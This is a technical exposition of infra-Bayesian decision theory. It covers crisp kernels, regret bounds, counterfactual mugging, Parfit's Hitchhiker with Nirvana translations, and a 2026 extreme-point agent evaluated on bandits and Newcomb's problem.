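Appel and Kosoy define an infra-Markov decision process by a crisp kernel, which assigns a credal set over next states to each state and action. Repeated semidirect products turn the kernel into a belief about histories. The process corresponds to an sa-rectangular robust process, in which nature sees the action and chooses afresh at every step. They define a version with hidden states in the same way, but its kernel gives credal sets over pairs of next state and observation.

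One of their theorems extends a standard result about Markov chains. If a crisp kernel maps any two different states to credal sets that are closer together than the states by at least some fixed factor, the chain has a single stationary belief, and repeated prediction converges to it from any crisp starting belief. The machine satisfies this condition. Without observations, the lowest probability that the machine is good converges to 1/3, the solution of x = 0.8x + 0.1(1 − x), and the highest converges to 3/4, the solution of x = 0.9x + 0.3(1 − x). The theorem covers much larger state spaces, but it does not establish how much computation the stationary belief requires there.

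With a single crisp kernel, as with the fresh-bias coin, nature's options never narrow with experience. The agent can learn if it instead has a prior over several such kernels. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses about a coin. Under one, each flip has a fresh bias between 0.4 and 0.6, and under the other, between 0.7 and 0.9. After ten heads, the normalising factors for g = 0 are 0.4¹⁰ and 0.7¹⁰, so the weight of the lower interval falls from 0.5 to 0.004. For g = 1, the factors are 0.6¹⁰ and 0.9¹⁰, and its weight falls to 0.017. If payoffs lie in [0, 1] and g is 0 or 1, each hypothesis keeps its original interval for the next flip. The agent therefore stores only two intervals and two weights, however many flips it has seen.

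Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) studies learning of this kind for an agent that repeatedly chooses among several options, or arms. Each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set of outcome distributions, and nature picks a distribution from it each round. The agent's *regret* is the total reward it could have guaranteed if it had known the credal sets, minus the total reward it received. Kosoy gives an algorithm with an upper bound on regret for hypotheses that resemble linear bandits, where an arm's expected reward is a linear function of its known features.

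Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) covers a wider range of problems, including reinforcement learning with finitely many states, and lets nature's choices depend on the whole history. Its upper and lower bounds on regret are not tight, but they determine which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn with regret that grows no faster than the number of rounds raised to some power less than one. The bounds do not measure how much arithmetic the agent needs, and Appel and Kosoy state that they do not address computational efficiency.

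## Counterfactual mugging: off-history value that depends on the policy

So far the agent could fix the off-history value g before comparing its options, because nothing it did after the observation changed what it would have received had the observation been different. *Counterfactual mugging* is a standard decision problem in which the agent can't do this. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for money, typically $100. On heads it pays the agent a larger sum, typically $10,000, only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

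Let an agent that neither pays nor receives anything have utility 0.5, and let the other utilities be as follows:

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Refuse on tails | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the policy of paying is better for the agent, but after tails, paying costs it 0.1 and can no longer gain it anything.

The predictor need not be perfect. If it is right with probability q, whatever the agent's policy, paying is worth 0.45 + 0.25q and refusing is worth 0.75 − 0.25q, so paying is better whenever q is above 0.6. This answers the objection that a perfect predictor cannot exist if the agent can run the predictor's program and do the opposite of its output.

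With a perfect predictor, the raw update on tails leaves each policy with a measure of 1/2 on its tails outcome. The expected value from heads becomes b, which is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for an agent that pays and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for one that refuses. Paying is worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.7 and refusing is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.5, the same values as before the toss. If the agent drops b and rescales the measures to 1, it gets 0.4 for paying and 0.5 for refusing, so it refuses.

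Storing a single b does not help. Suppose the agent planned to pay, so it recorded b = 0.5 as the value of heads. If it uses that number for both options, it values paying at 0.7 and refusing at 0.75. It therefore refuses, even though only agents that pay can get the 0.5.

The agent can write the dependence in two ways. It can treat "heads" as one outcome and let g be 1 or 0.5 depending on its policy. Or it can include the reward in the history, so that "heads with a reward" and "heads without" are separate outcomes with fixed values, and let the probabilities depend on its policy. The second way uses a belief function, which maps policies to inframeasures. Both ways give the same numbers after the update.

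Uncertainty about the predictor need not add points. If the agent knows only that q is between 0.7 and 1, b ranges from 0.425 to 0.5 for paying and from 0.25 to 0.325 for refusing. All the points for a given policy have the same measure, so only the one with the lowest b is minimal, and each policy still has one minimal point. Paying is worth 0.625 and refusing is worth 0.5.

### One scale for all policies

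Normalising is usually harmless because it shifts and rescales every value in the same way. Here the agent has a different posterior for each policy and could easily normalise each one separately. It would then subtract 0.5 for paying and 0.25 for refusing, and divide both results by 1/2. This gives 0.4 for paying and 0.5 for refusing, the same values as if it had dropped b. The two subtractions differ by 0.25, which is exactly what a payer gains on heads.

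*Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, the post on policies in the original infra-Bayesian sequence, therefore normalises the belief function as a whole. Across all policies, the lowest value of the function 0 must be 0, and the highest value of the function 1 must be 1. For an update, the common shift is the lowest value that any available policy gets if everything after the observation is worth 0. The common divisor is the highest value that any of them gets if everything after the observation is worth 1, minus that shift.

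In the mugging, refusing gives the shift, 0.25, and paying gives the highest value, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the divisor is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The updated point for paying is (2/3; 1/3), with a value of 0.6, and the updated point for refusing is (2/3; 0), with a value of 1/3, so the agent pays.

Other common scales would also work. Appel later changed the second condition to require that the function 1 have value 1 under the policy that makes it lowest. This changes the divisor to 0.5 and the values to 0.9 and 0.5, but the order stays the same. He also came to prefer raw updates for this kind of work. If an agent updates one belief on several overlapping events, scales each result separately, and then takes their union, the combined belief is distorted. With raw updates, the agent can combine the results first and then apply one shift and one divisor.

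With a common scale, the consistency result from Ellsberg's urn extends to belief functions. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* proves that, for any fixed behaviour on the histories that did not happen, the updated agent ranks its possible continuations as it did at the start.

The common divisor also affects how the agent weighs hypotheses. Suppose it gives weight 1/2 to the predictor story and 1/2 to a hypothesis in which nobody predicts anything and heads is always worth 0.5. Both hypotheses give tails a probability of 1/2, but the divisor is 0.75 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so after tails the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. As with the earlier mixtures, the new weights reflect how much the agent's choice matters under each hypothesis, and are not evidence for the predictor. Paying is now worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 and refusing is worth 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, so paying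 is still better, as it was under the prior values of 0.575 and 0.5.

### How many posteriors there are

One yes-or-no decision gives two posteriors, and the number grows very quickly with more decisions. Suppose that in each of T rounds the agent chooses one of two actions and then sees one of two observations. A deterministic policy specifies an action for each sequence of earlier observations, because the policy already determines the earlier actions. As with nature's choices for the fresh-bias coin, there are 2^(2ᵀ − 1) policies, or 128 for three rounds.

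An observed history rules out the policies that could not have produced it. The rest differ in what they would have done on other histories, in what they will do from now on, or in both. For T = 3 the counts are:

| Rounds seen | Policies left | Ways to act off the history | Ways to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 1 | 128 |
| 1 | 64 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 2 |

Each policy can produce eight histories in three rounds, so an inframeasure with a single point takes nine numbers, and the whole belief function takes 128 × 9 = 1,152. An ordinary environment, which responds only to what the agent has done and seen, takes 42 numbers, one for each of the 2 + 8 + 32 situations in which it produces an observation. The extra numbers let the environment depend on the policy in an arbitrary way. Updating still doesn't lengthen any policy's list of points, but the agent has 128 of these lists.

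### Three ways to store the family

The first is to fix the off-history policy in advance. The agent decides what it would have done on every other history and compares only continuations. In the three-round example, this leaves 8 posteriors after the first round instead of 64, and 2 after the second instead of 32. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* defines its update this way, with the off-history policy as an input.

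In the mugging, the agent makes no choice on heads, and the predictor's reward depends on what the agent does on tails, which is still open. Fixing the off-history policy therefore does not reduce the problem to one posterior. The consistency theorem takes the off-history policy as given, so if that policy was poor, the agent finds the best continuation for it, which may not belong to the best policy overall. The agent also has to know what it would have done in every situation it did not meet. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* treats this as a theoretical gold standard that real agents do not satisfy.

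The agent can also keep the original belief and update only when a query arrives, as with the deferred updates of the entropy-penalised belief. For each policy it considers, it evaluates the original belief with the true utility on every history. It never stores a value of b, so it cannot store the wrong one. In the mugging, it keeps one probability and four utilities, and computes 0.7 and 0.5 when it needs them. This method is best when the predictor's behaviour has a short description. The drawback is that the agent must remember every excluded history, since it may need that history's value for a policy it has not yet considered.

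The agent can also store the posteriors as an updated belief function with one inframeasure per policy. This makes queries fast, and each inframeasure shrinks as histories drop out. After two of the three rounds, each inframeasure has two weights and a value for b, so all 32 take 96 numbers. If the off-history policy is fixed, only two inframeasures remain, and they take six numbers. The agent does most of the work at the beginning, when it constructs all 128 inframeasures.

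*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* has two results that limit how much the agent has to construct. The first concerns *partial policies*, which leave some situations undecided. A belief function covers all 723 of these for three rounds, but the inframeasures for the 128 complete policies determine the rest, so the agent can omit the other 595. The second is that a belief function must satisfy a continuity condition, under which changing the policy in the distant future has only a small effect on what happens now. The agent can then ignore decisions beyond some date with a small error. The condition rules out a predictor that rewards only agents who will cooperate in every round forever, because a single lapse in round one million would change the reward today.

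The agent can store even fewer numbers when the predictor looks at only part of the policy. If it predicts r yes-or-no decisions, all policies that agree on those decisions have the same ordinary environment, so the agent can store 2ʳ environments instead of an inframeasure for each policy. For three rounds and a single predicted decision, this takes 2 × 42 = 84 numbers instead of 1,152.

### What a state has to record

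The agent can also combine the family into one belief over a larger set of outcomes. The information each outcome has to include depends on how the agent's policy can affect the world. The theory distinguishes three kinds of belief function.

An *acausal* belief function may depend on the policy in any way. Representing it as a single belief requires states that record both the policy and the history. The agent then evaluates a policy by updating on the event that this is its policy. In general, this representation is no smaller than the original family. For three rounds it has 128 × 8 = 1,024 states, one for each weight in the family.

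A *pseudocausal* belief function needs only the history. If a point in one policy's inframeasure puts all its weight on histories that a second policy could also have produced, pseudocausality requires that the point also belong to the second policy's inframeasure. The agent's behaviour in situations that have probability 0 therefore cannot make a difference. To evaluate a policy, the agent updates on the event that the policy could produce the history, and gives the highest possible value to every history that contradicts the policy. The worst case then excludes those histories where possible.

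A *causal* belief function comes from a set of environments that respond to the agent's actions but have no access to its policy. Its states are *deterministic environments*, each specifying an observation for every sequence of actions.

| Rounds | Policy with history | History alone | Deterministic environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 64 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 64 | 16,384 |

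Causal belief functions satisfy the strictest condition but have the largest state space in the last two rows, because one deterministic environment has to cover every policy, including responses to actions that a given policy never takes. An agent rarely needs to list these states. A causal belief can often be written as a process with a few hidden states and a transition rule, like the machine that is either good or worn, and a planning algorithm can use that process directly.

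Counterfactual mugging is pseudocausal under the definition above. The point for an agent that pays includes the history in which it pays on tails, which an agent that refuses cannot produce. Likewise, the point for an agent that refuses includes a history that an agent that pays cannot produce, so neither point has to be in the other policy's set. The mugging is one belief over four histories with two extreme points. One gives probability 1/2 each to "heads with a reward" and "tails and pays", and the other gives 1/2 each to "heads without a reward" and "tails and refuses".

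### Hard-coding each policy

The same idea turns the mugging into a causal problem. The agent imagines two environments. In one, the predictor has a fixed prediction that the agent will pay, and in the other that it will refuse. If the agent ever acts against the prediction, the history ends in a special state called *Nirvana*, with a very high value N. The agent does not know which environment it is in, and takes the worst case over the two:

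| Policy | Prediction "pays" | Prediction "refuses" |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | 0.7 | 0.25 + 0.5N |
| Refuse on tails | 0.5 + 0.5N | 0.5 |

If N is large, the worst case for each policy is the environment that predicts it correctly, so the agent gets 0.7 for paying and 0.5 for refusing. Nirvana never happens in the worst case. It only raises the agent's utility in environments that predict wrongly, so that they aren't the worst case. With these utilities, N must be at least 0.9 for both values to hold, so a Nirvana worth 1 is enough.

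The translation replaces one point per policy with a single list that has one entry for each hard-coded policy, and it adds Nirvana as an extra outcome. The agent needs at most 128 entries for three rounds, or 2ʳ if the predictor looks at r decisions. But the update no longer depends on what the agent chooses after the observation. On tails, the entry for "pays" becomes a measure of 1/2 with b = 0.5, and the entry for "refuses" becomes a measure of 1/2 with b = 0.25, whatever the agent then does. The dependence on policy now affects how many entries the list starts with, and the list can't grow because one linear map updates all of it.

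If the agent also makes choices off the observed history, b still depends on them, and the agent must fix them or keep them as variables. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* uses an infinite N, so the update would put an infinite value into b whenever an entry gives Nirvana positive probability on a history that did not happen. The update therefore deletes such entries first. The infinite value also complicates combining several causal hypotheses in a prior, because the agent has to remove the entries with Nirvana, mix what remains, and then add Nirvana again. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* says a finite N should avoid most of these complications, but wrong predictions are then harder to exclude.

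*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* treats counterfactual mugging and several related problems in a newer version of the theory, which replaces probability distributions with more general objects called contributions. It also translates each problem into a decision process with hidden states. The translation can change the problem, so one theorem gives a sufficient condition for an agent that solves the translated problem to approximate the best decision in the original.

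### Parfit's Hitchhiker

In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an agent is stranded in a desert. A driver offers to take it to town for a payment on arrival, but drives away if he predicts that the agent won't pay. Appel worked through a version in which the driver is right 99% of the time. Dying in the desert has utility 0, reaching town and paying has 0.4, and reaching town without paying has 0.5.

A policy of paying is worth 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 and a policy of refusing is worth 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If the agent updates on having reached town, b is 0 for both policies because death is worth 0, so the update leaves both values unchanged. Normalising each policy separately would still reverse the choice, because of the separate divisors rather than the separate shifts that reversed it in the mugging. Dividing 0.396 by 0.99 and 0.005 by 0.01 gives 0.4 and 0.5, so the agent would refuse.

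Hard-coding the policies gives these values after the update:

| Policy | Prediction "pays" | Prediction "refuses" | Worst case, N = 100 | Worst case, N = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.396 | 0.01N | 0.396 | 0.01 |
| Refuse | 0.99N | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

With N = 100 the translation reproduces the original values. With N = 1 the agent still pays, but the value of paying falls from 0.396 to 0.01. The worst case for an agent that intends to pay is now that the driver predicts it will refuse and leaves it in the desert. The agent can prove him wrong only if it reaches town, which has a probability of 0.01 under that prediction.

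Appel points out that small changes to such problems can make the agent choose wrongly. For example, suppose the agent could also refuse the ride and walk to a nearby camp, for a guaranteed utility of 0.05. In the original problem, it should take the ride and pay, but in the translated problem with N = 1, the ride is worth 0.01, so it walks.

Appel also found that the translation preserves every value if utilities lie between 0 and xN. Here x is the smallest of a set of ratios, one for each possible misprediction, capped at 1. Each ratio is the probability that the agent gets to act against the misprediction, divided by the *total variation distance* between what happens under the misprediction and what happens under a correct prediction. This distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event.

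In the mugging, a misprediction changes the entire distribution, so the distance is 1. The agent can disprove the misprediction with probability 1/2, so x is 1/2, and N = 2 is enough for any utilities between 0 and 1. For the hitchhiker, x is 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101, so with utilities up to 0.5 the condition requires N to be at least 49.5. For the utilities in the example, N = 39.6 is enough.

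If the driver never makes a mistake, no finite N works. Under the prediction "refuses", the agent dies in the desert whatever its policy, so both policies have a worst case of 0. The belief function isn't pseudocausal either, because certain death is a point for the policy of refusing and is also consistent with the policy of paying. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* can still translate such problems by adding a label to every history that ends in Nirvana. The label records whether the history is possible even when its probability is 0, and an infinite Nirvana that is merely possible is enough to keep a point from being the worst case. An agent that doesn't need the causal form can avoid the labels by storing the original belief function. After the update, this has one weight and one b for each policy, (1; 0) for paying and (0; 0) for refusing, and the values are 0.4 for paying and 0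 for refusing.

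## A 2026 agent that stores extreme points

Aryal and colleagues built an agent that stores its beliefs as a list of a-measures and acts on them. They describe it in a workshop paper at the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference and provide the code in the Project-Newcomb repository. The agent handles *bandits*, in which it repeatedly pulls one of several arms and receives a random reward, and Newcomb-like problems, in which the payoff also depends on a prediction of what the agent will do. Both kinds of problem are *stateless*, meaning an action affects the reward but not the situation the agent faces next.

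### What the agent stores

The agent's belief consists of a point list and a *world model*, the part of the program that determines how to represent measures and past observations for one type of problem. The agent builds its list from singletons (lists of one a-measure) by taking mixtures and unions. It can nest these operations, for example by taking a union of mixtures or a mixture of unions.

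In a bandit with one arm, the world model replaces the whole history with two integers, the number of pulls N and the number of rewards R. A measure is a set of pairs (cᵢ, pᵢ), in which cᵢ is the prior weight of the hypothesis that the arm pays with probability pᵢ. The probability of what the agent has seen is then

sum over i of cᵢ pᵢᴿ (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻ᴿ.

Suppose the agent gives equal weight to reward probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 and receives 7 rewards in 10 pulls. These results are 29.6 times as likely under 0.7 as under 0.3, so the weight of 0.7 rises to 0.967, and the next pull gives a reward with probability 0.687. Ten pulls have 1,024 possible sequences of results, but the agent needs only the number of pulls and the number of rewards, and this would still be true after a million pulls.

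The compression loses no information because each hypothesis fixes pᵢ for the whole run, which makes every ordering of the same results equally probable. This is true of the two-bias coin, but under the fresh-bias belief two histories with the same counts can have different probabilities.

With several arms, the world model keeps separate counts and a separate set of pairs for each. This works if the agent's beliefs about the arms are independent, so that it learns nothing about one arm by pulling another. Otherwise, each hypothesis has to specify a probability for every arm. Counts still suffice, but the number of hypotheses can grow quickly with the number of arms. With ten possible probabilities for each of six arms, separate sets take 60 pairs, while a joint set may need a million hypotheses.

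The agent also stores a finite set of policies, including ones that choose arms at random. If it allows probabilities in steps of 0.1, the resulting grid has 11 policies for two arms and 92,378 for ten. For an ordinary bandit, a linear program could find the best policy without this grid, because the value under each a-measure is linear in the policy's probabilities. When the payoff depends on a prediction of the policy, the value may not be linear, and searching a grid is a simple alternative.

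### One decision and one update

In each round, the agent computes the worst-case value of every policy in the set and selects the policy with the highest one. It draws an action from that policy and passes both the action and the policy to the environment, because a predictor may respond to the policy itself. When the observation arrives, the agent applies the raw update to every a-measure on the list, updates the counts and normalises. It doesn't search for new extreme points because the update never creates any.

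Aryal and colleagues set the off-history value g equal to the return function f, which gives the agent's total reward on a complete history. The agent therefore values each excluded history at the total reward it would have received there. The same choice kept an agent to its plans in the Ellsberg urn example.

Their *trap bandit* is a good problem for following one cycle through. One of two arms pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe, with only these payoffs, or risky, in which case the better arm is also a trap that sometimes gives −1000. The reported regrets correspond to runs of 100 pulls and a probability of 0.01 for this catastrophe, so one pull of the trap is worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 on average.

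The agent starts with two a-measures, one for safe worlds and one for risky worlds. Each is an even mixture of the two arrangements of the arms, and the belief is their union. So the agent has a prior over which arm is better, but assumes the worst about whether the world is safe.

Take a version with only two pulls. At first the arms look alike, so the agent chooses at random. Suppose it pulls arm 1 and receives 1. Arm 1 is now the better arm with probability 0.7, in safe and risky worlds alike. The value of the other results goes into b. If the agent would have stayed with arm 1 after a 0, and switched after a catastrophe, the total values are:

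| | b | Pull arm 1 next | Pull arm 2 next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Risky | −6.24 | −8.95 | −7.03 |

The theory requires b to be at least 0. Adding a large enough constant to every reward ensures this and raises all four totals equally. The risky a-measure gives the lower value for both choices, so the agent compares only the values in the second row and pulls arm 2. It leaves the first arm because that arm paid.

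With a single a-measure on the list, the update reduces to Bayes' rule, so the agent should behave exactly like a Bayesian. Aryal and colleagues compared it with a Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandits without traps, in which the second arm was better by varying amounts. Both agents began with a uniform prior over the same grid of reward probabilities. With matched random seeds, their choices and regrets were identical. Since this agreement follows from the mathematics, the experiment tests whether the program implements the update correctly.

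### The price of caution

In the trap bandit, the agent is compared with Bayesian agents that assign a prior probability to risky worlds. *Greedy* agents pull the arm with the highest expected reward. *Thompson sampling* agents draw one hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and pull the best arm for that hypothesis. Regret is the expected reward lost relative to an agent that knows the true world.

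| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior for risky | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
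| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

In a risky world, each pull of the trap instead of the other arm adds 9.6 to an agent's regret. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret therefore corresponds to one pull of the trap, while that of the greedy agent with the wrong prior corresponds to between 63 and 64 pulls. The greedy agent keeps pulling the trap until its first catastrophe, which proves that the world isn't safe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls of the trap is 63%, close to the reported rate of 65%.

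The size of the advantage depends on how wrong the prior is. If a Bayesian gives probability a to a risky world, the better arm is worth 0.7 − 10a and the other 0.3, so a greedy Bayesian avoids the better arm whenever a is above 0.04. A prior of 0.05 would be badly wrong about a population in which 99% of worlds are risky, but it would produce nearly the same cautious behaviour as the correct prior, as would a prior of 0.5. The experiment shows that a union protects the agent against a prior that gives the danger almost no probability, but most Bayesian priors would have protected it too.

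When 99% of worlds are safe, the same caution loses far more reward than it saves. A regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 pulls of the worse arm, each adding 0.4. The agent works out which arm gives more reward and then avoids it for the rest of the run. It can't correct this from experience, because pulling the worse arm provides no evidence about whether the better one is a trap.

A median can miss rare, large losses, so the average matters too. In a risky world, the greedy Bayesian with a prior of 0.01 loses about 608 on average before it learns to stop. Risky worlds make up 1% of the total, so they add about 6 to its average regret. The infra-Bayesian agent loses far more than 6 in almost every run.

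### A bandit with nothing to learn

Another experiment gives the agent an interval for each arm's reward probability, instead of hypotheses in which those probabilities are fixed. The interval is 0.3 to 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 to 0.8 for arm 2. An unknown and possibly adversarial mechanism sets both probabilities again before every pull. The worst case for any policy is that they are always 0.3 and 0.4, so the infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2 and gets an average reward of at least 0.4.

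The Bayesian agents in this comparison are each certain of one corner of the allowed region. One that is certain of a corner where arm 1 is better always pulls arm 1, and in its worst case for regret, (0.3, 0.8), it loses 0.5 per pull. The infra-Bayesian agent loses at most 0.3 per pull, at (0.7, 0.4). Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the region would also choose arm 2. They argue that the intervals alone determine the infra-Bayesian agent's choice, while a Bayesian has to add a prior.

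The paper's title and abstract emphasise worst-case performance, which can refer to reward or regret. The agent maximises its worst-case reward. An agent that minimised its worst-case regret would pull arm 1 with probability 0.375, which limits its expected regret to 0.1875 per pull but guarantees an expected reward of only 0.3625.

This bandit is also an easy case for the point list. The region has four corners, but (0.3, 0.4) has the lowest probability for both arms, so the other three never determine the value of a policy. An agent that stored only this corner would make the same choices.

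Aryal and colleagues list linear regret among their limitations. Regret is linear when it grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the agent never closes the gap to the best policy. At (0.7, 0.4), the gap stays at 0.3 per pull. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the benchmark. Kosoy's definition for imprecise bandits compares the agent's reward only with what it could have guaranteed. Here the agent receives the guaranteed 0.4, so its expected regret under this definition is never positive. In the trap bandit, the benchmark depends on how the hypotheses are chosen. If safe and risky worlds belong to one imprecise hypothesis, the best guarantee is 0.3 per pull. If they are separate hypotheses, the benchmark in a safe world is 0.7, and the agent falls short of it by 0.4 on nearly every pull.

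### Newcomb's problem

In *Newcomb's problem*, the agent chooses between taking only an opaque box and taking both that box and a transparent one. In the version tested, the transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. A policy takes only the opaque box, or *one-boxes*, with probability p. A predictor of accuracy α reads the policy and predicts one-boxing with probability (2α − 1)p + 1 − α. The expected payoff is therefore

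11 − 10α + (20α − 11)p.

The coefficient of p is 0 when the accuracy α is 0.55. Above this accuracy, the agent should always one-box, for an average of 10α. Below it, the agent should always take both boxes, for an average of 11 − 10α. At exactly 0.55, every policy averages 5.5. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy throughout.

The agent knows the accuracy and all the payoffs, so each policy has only one a-measure and the agent doesn't need to take a worst case. It succeeds because it evaluates whole policies and allows the prediction to depend on them. Aryal and colleagues compare it with *causal decision theory* by argument, not by simulation. That theory recommends taking both boxes because the choice can't change their contents. They say the same approach finds the best policies in related games, some of which require a random choice. One is Death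 in Damascus, in which the agent tries to avoid the city where a predictor expects it to go.

A small change would test the infra-Bayesian part of the program too. If the agent knew only that α is between 0.5 and 0.9, each policy would need two a-measures, one for each end of the range. In the worst case, one-boxing is worth 5 and two-boxing is worth 2, but choosing at random with p = 1/2 is worth 5.5 whatever α is. The agent would have to use the union, the dependence on policy and the grid of random policies to find this answer.

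### Does the design stay tractable?

Aryal and colleagues call the agent computationally tractable because it stores only extreme points and compresses histories and beliefs. They report no run times, memory use or experiments with lists of increasing length, so the claim rests on the design. The design is clearly sufficient for their own tasks, but those tasks involve almost nothing that makes a point list grow. In the trap bandit, for example, the agent has two a-measures with two components each, and the hundredth pull takes no more arithmetic than the first.

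None of them has a hidden state that changes. Each hypothesis about an arm is fixed, so the agent never performs the prediction step that increased the number of points for the good or worn machine. If the arms' probabilities could drift within intervals from pull to pull, the list could grow with time. Total counts would also no longer be enough, because recent rewards would be better evidence than old ones.

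The agent also chooses greedily in the trap bandit, without planning later pulls. To plan, it would have to consider the counts it might reach. For two arms with two possible rewards, there are 176,851 possible sets of counts after 100 pulls, and about 4.4 million across the earlier stages. Backward recursion can handle that many for a single a-measure. With a union of fixed hypotheses, however, taking a separate worst case at every step would allow the world to switch between safe and unsafe from one step to the next, which is a more pessimistic problem than the original.

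Mixtures stay small because the agent mixes its hypotheses before taking unions. A mixture of singletons is one point, so the union of two such mixtures has two points. Now suppose that one of ten arms is better than the rest and that, for each possible best arm, the agent is separately uncertain whether the world is safe. Its belief is then a mixture of ten two-point unions. This agent stores its belief as a single infradistribution, which can take 1,024 points in this case. Storing the ten two-point lists and their weights separately would avoid the expansion.

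The largest omission concerns g. In the two-pull trap bandit, b for risky worlds was −6.24, assuming the agent would have stayed with arm 1 after a 0. If it would have switched, b is −8.21. Setting g equal to the return function therefore does not determine b until the agent specifies what it would have done on the excluded histories. In this example b is the same for both remaining choices, so it does not affect how they rank. With a predictor and several rounds, the agent would need a different b for different policies, as in counterfactual mugging. This problem does not arise in the Newcomb experiment, because its measures and histories have no internal state for an observation to update.

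*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an overview of the subject, already covers multi-step problems. It treats them as decision processes whose transitions are given by credal sets, and gives an algorithm for finding optimal policies over finite horizons. It also describes how to merge states, so that an agent can ignore detailed dynamics and still have a guarantee for the full process. Merging states could do for these problems what counts do for bandits, though it loses detail that counts preserve. Aryal and colleagues name multi-step decisions as future work, some of it under way. Their program handles only finitely many outcomes, non-negative a-measures and small sets of hypotheses. They leave open how to extend it to continuous states, large hypothesis classes and *function approximation*, which replaces tables of values with a fitted function such as a neural network.

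Large hypothesis classes can be a problem even without hidden states or long-term planning. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Pathak (2026) presents joint work with Kosoy that identifies a class of robust bandits an agent can learn efficiently in both data and computation. Earlier work had established only efficiency in data. Pathak and Kosoy also prove that most ways of generalising this class make the problem NP-hard. An agent with a handful of hypotheses about two arms is far from the cases where this hardness matters, so its speed there is no evidence about richer bandits.
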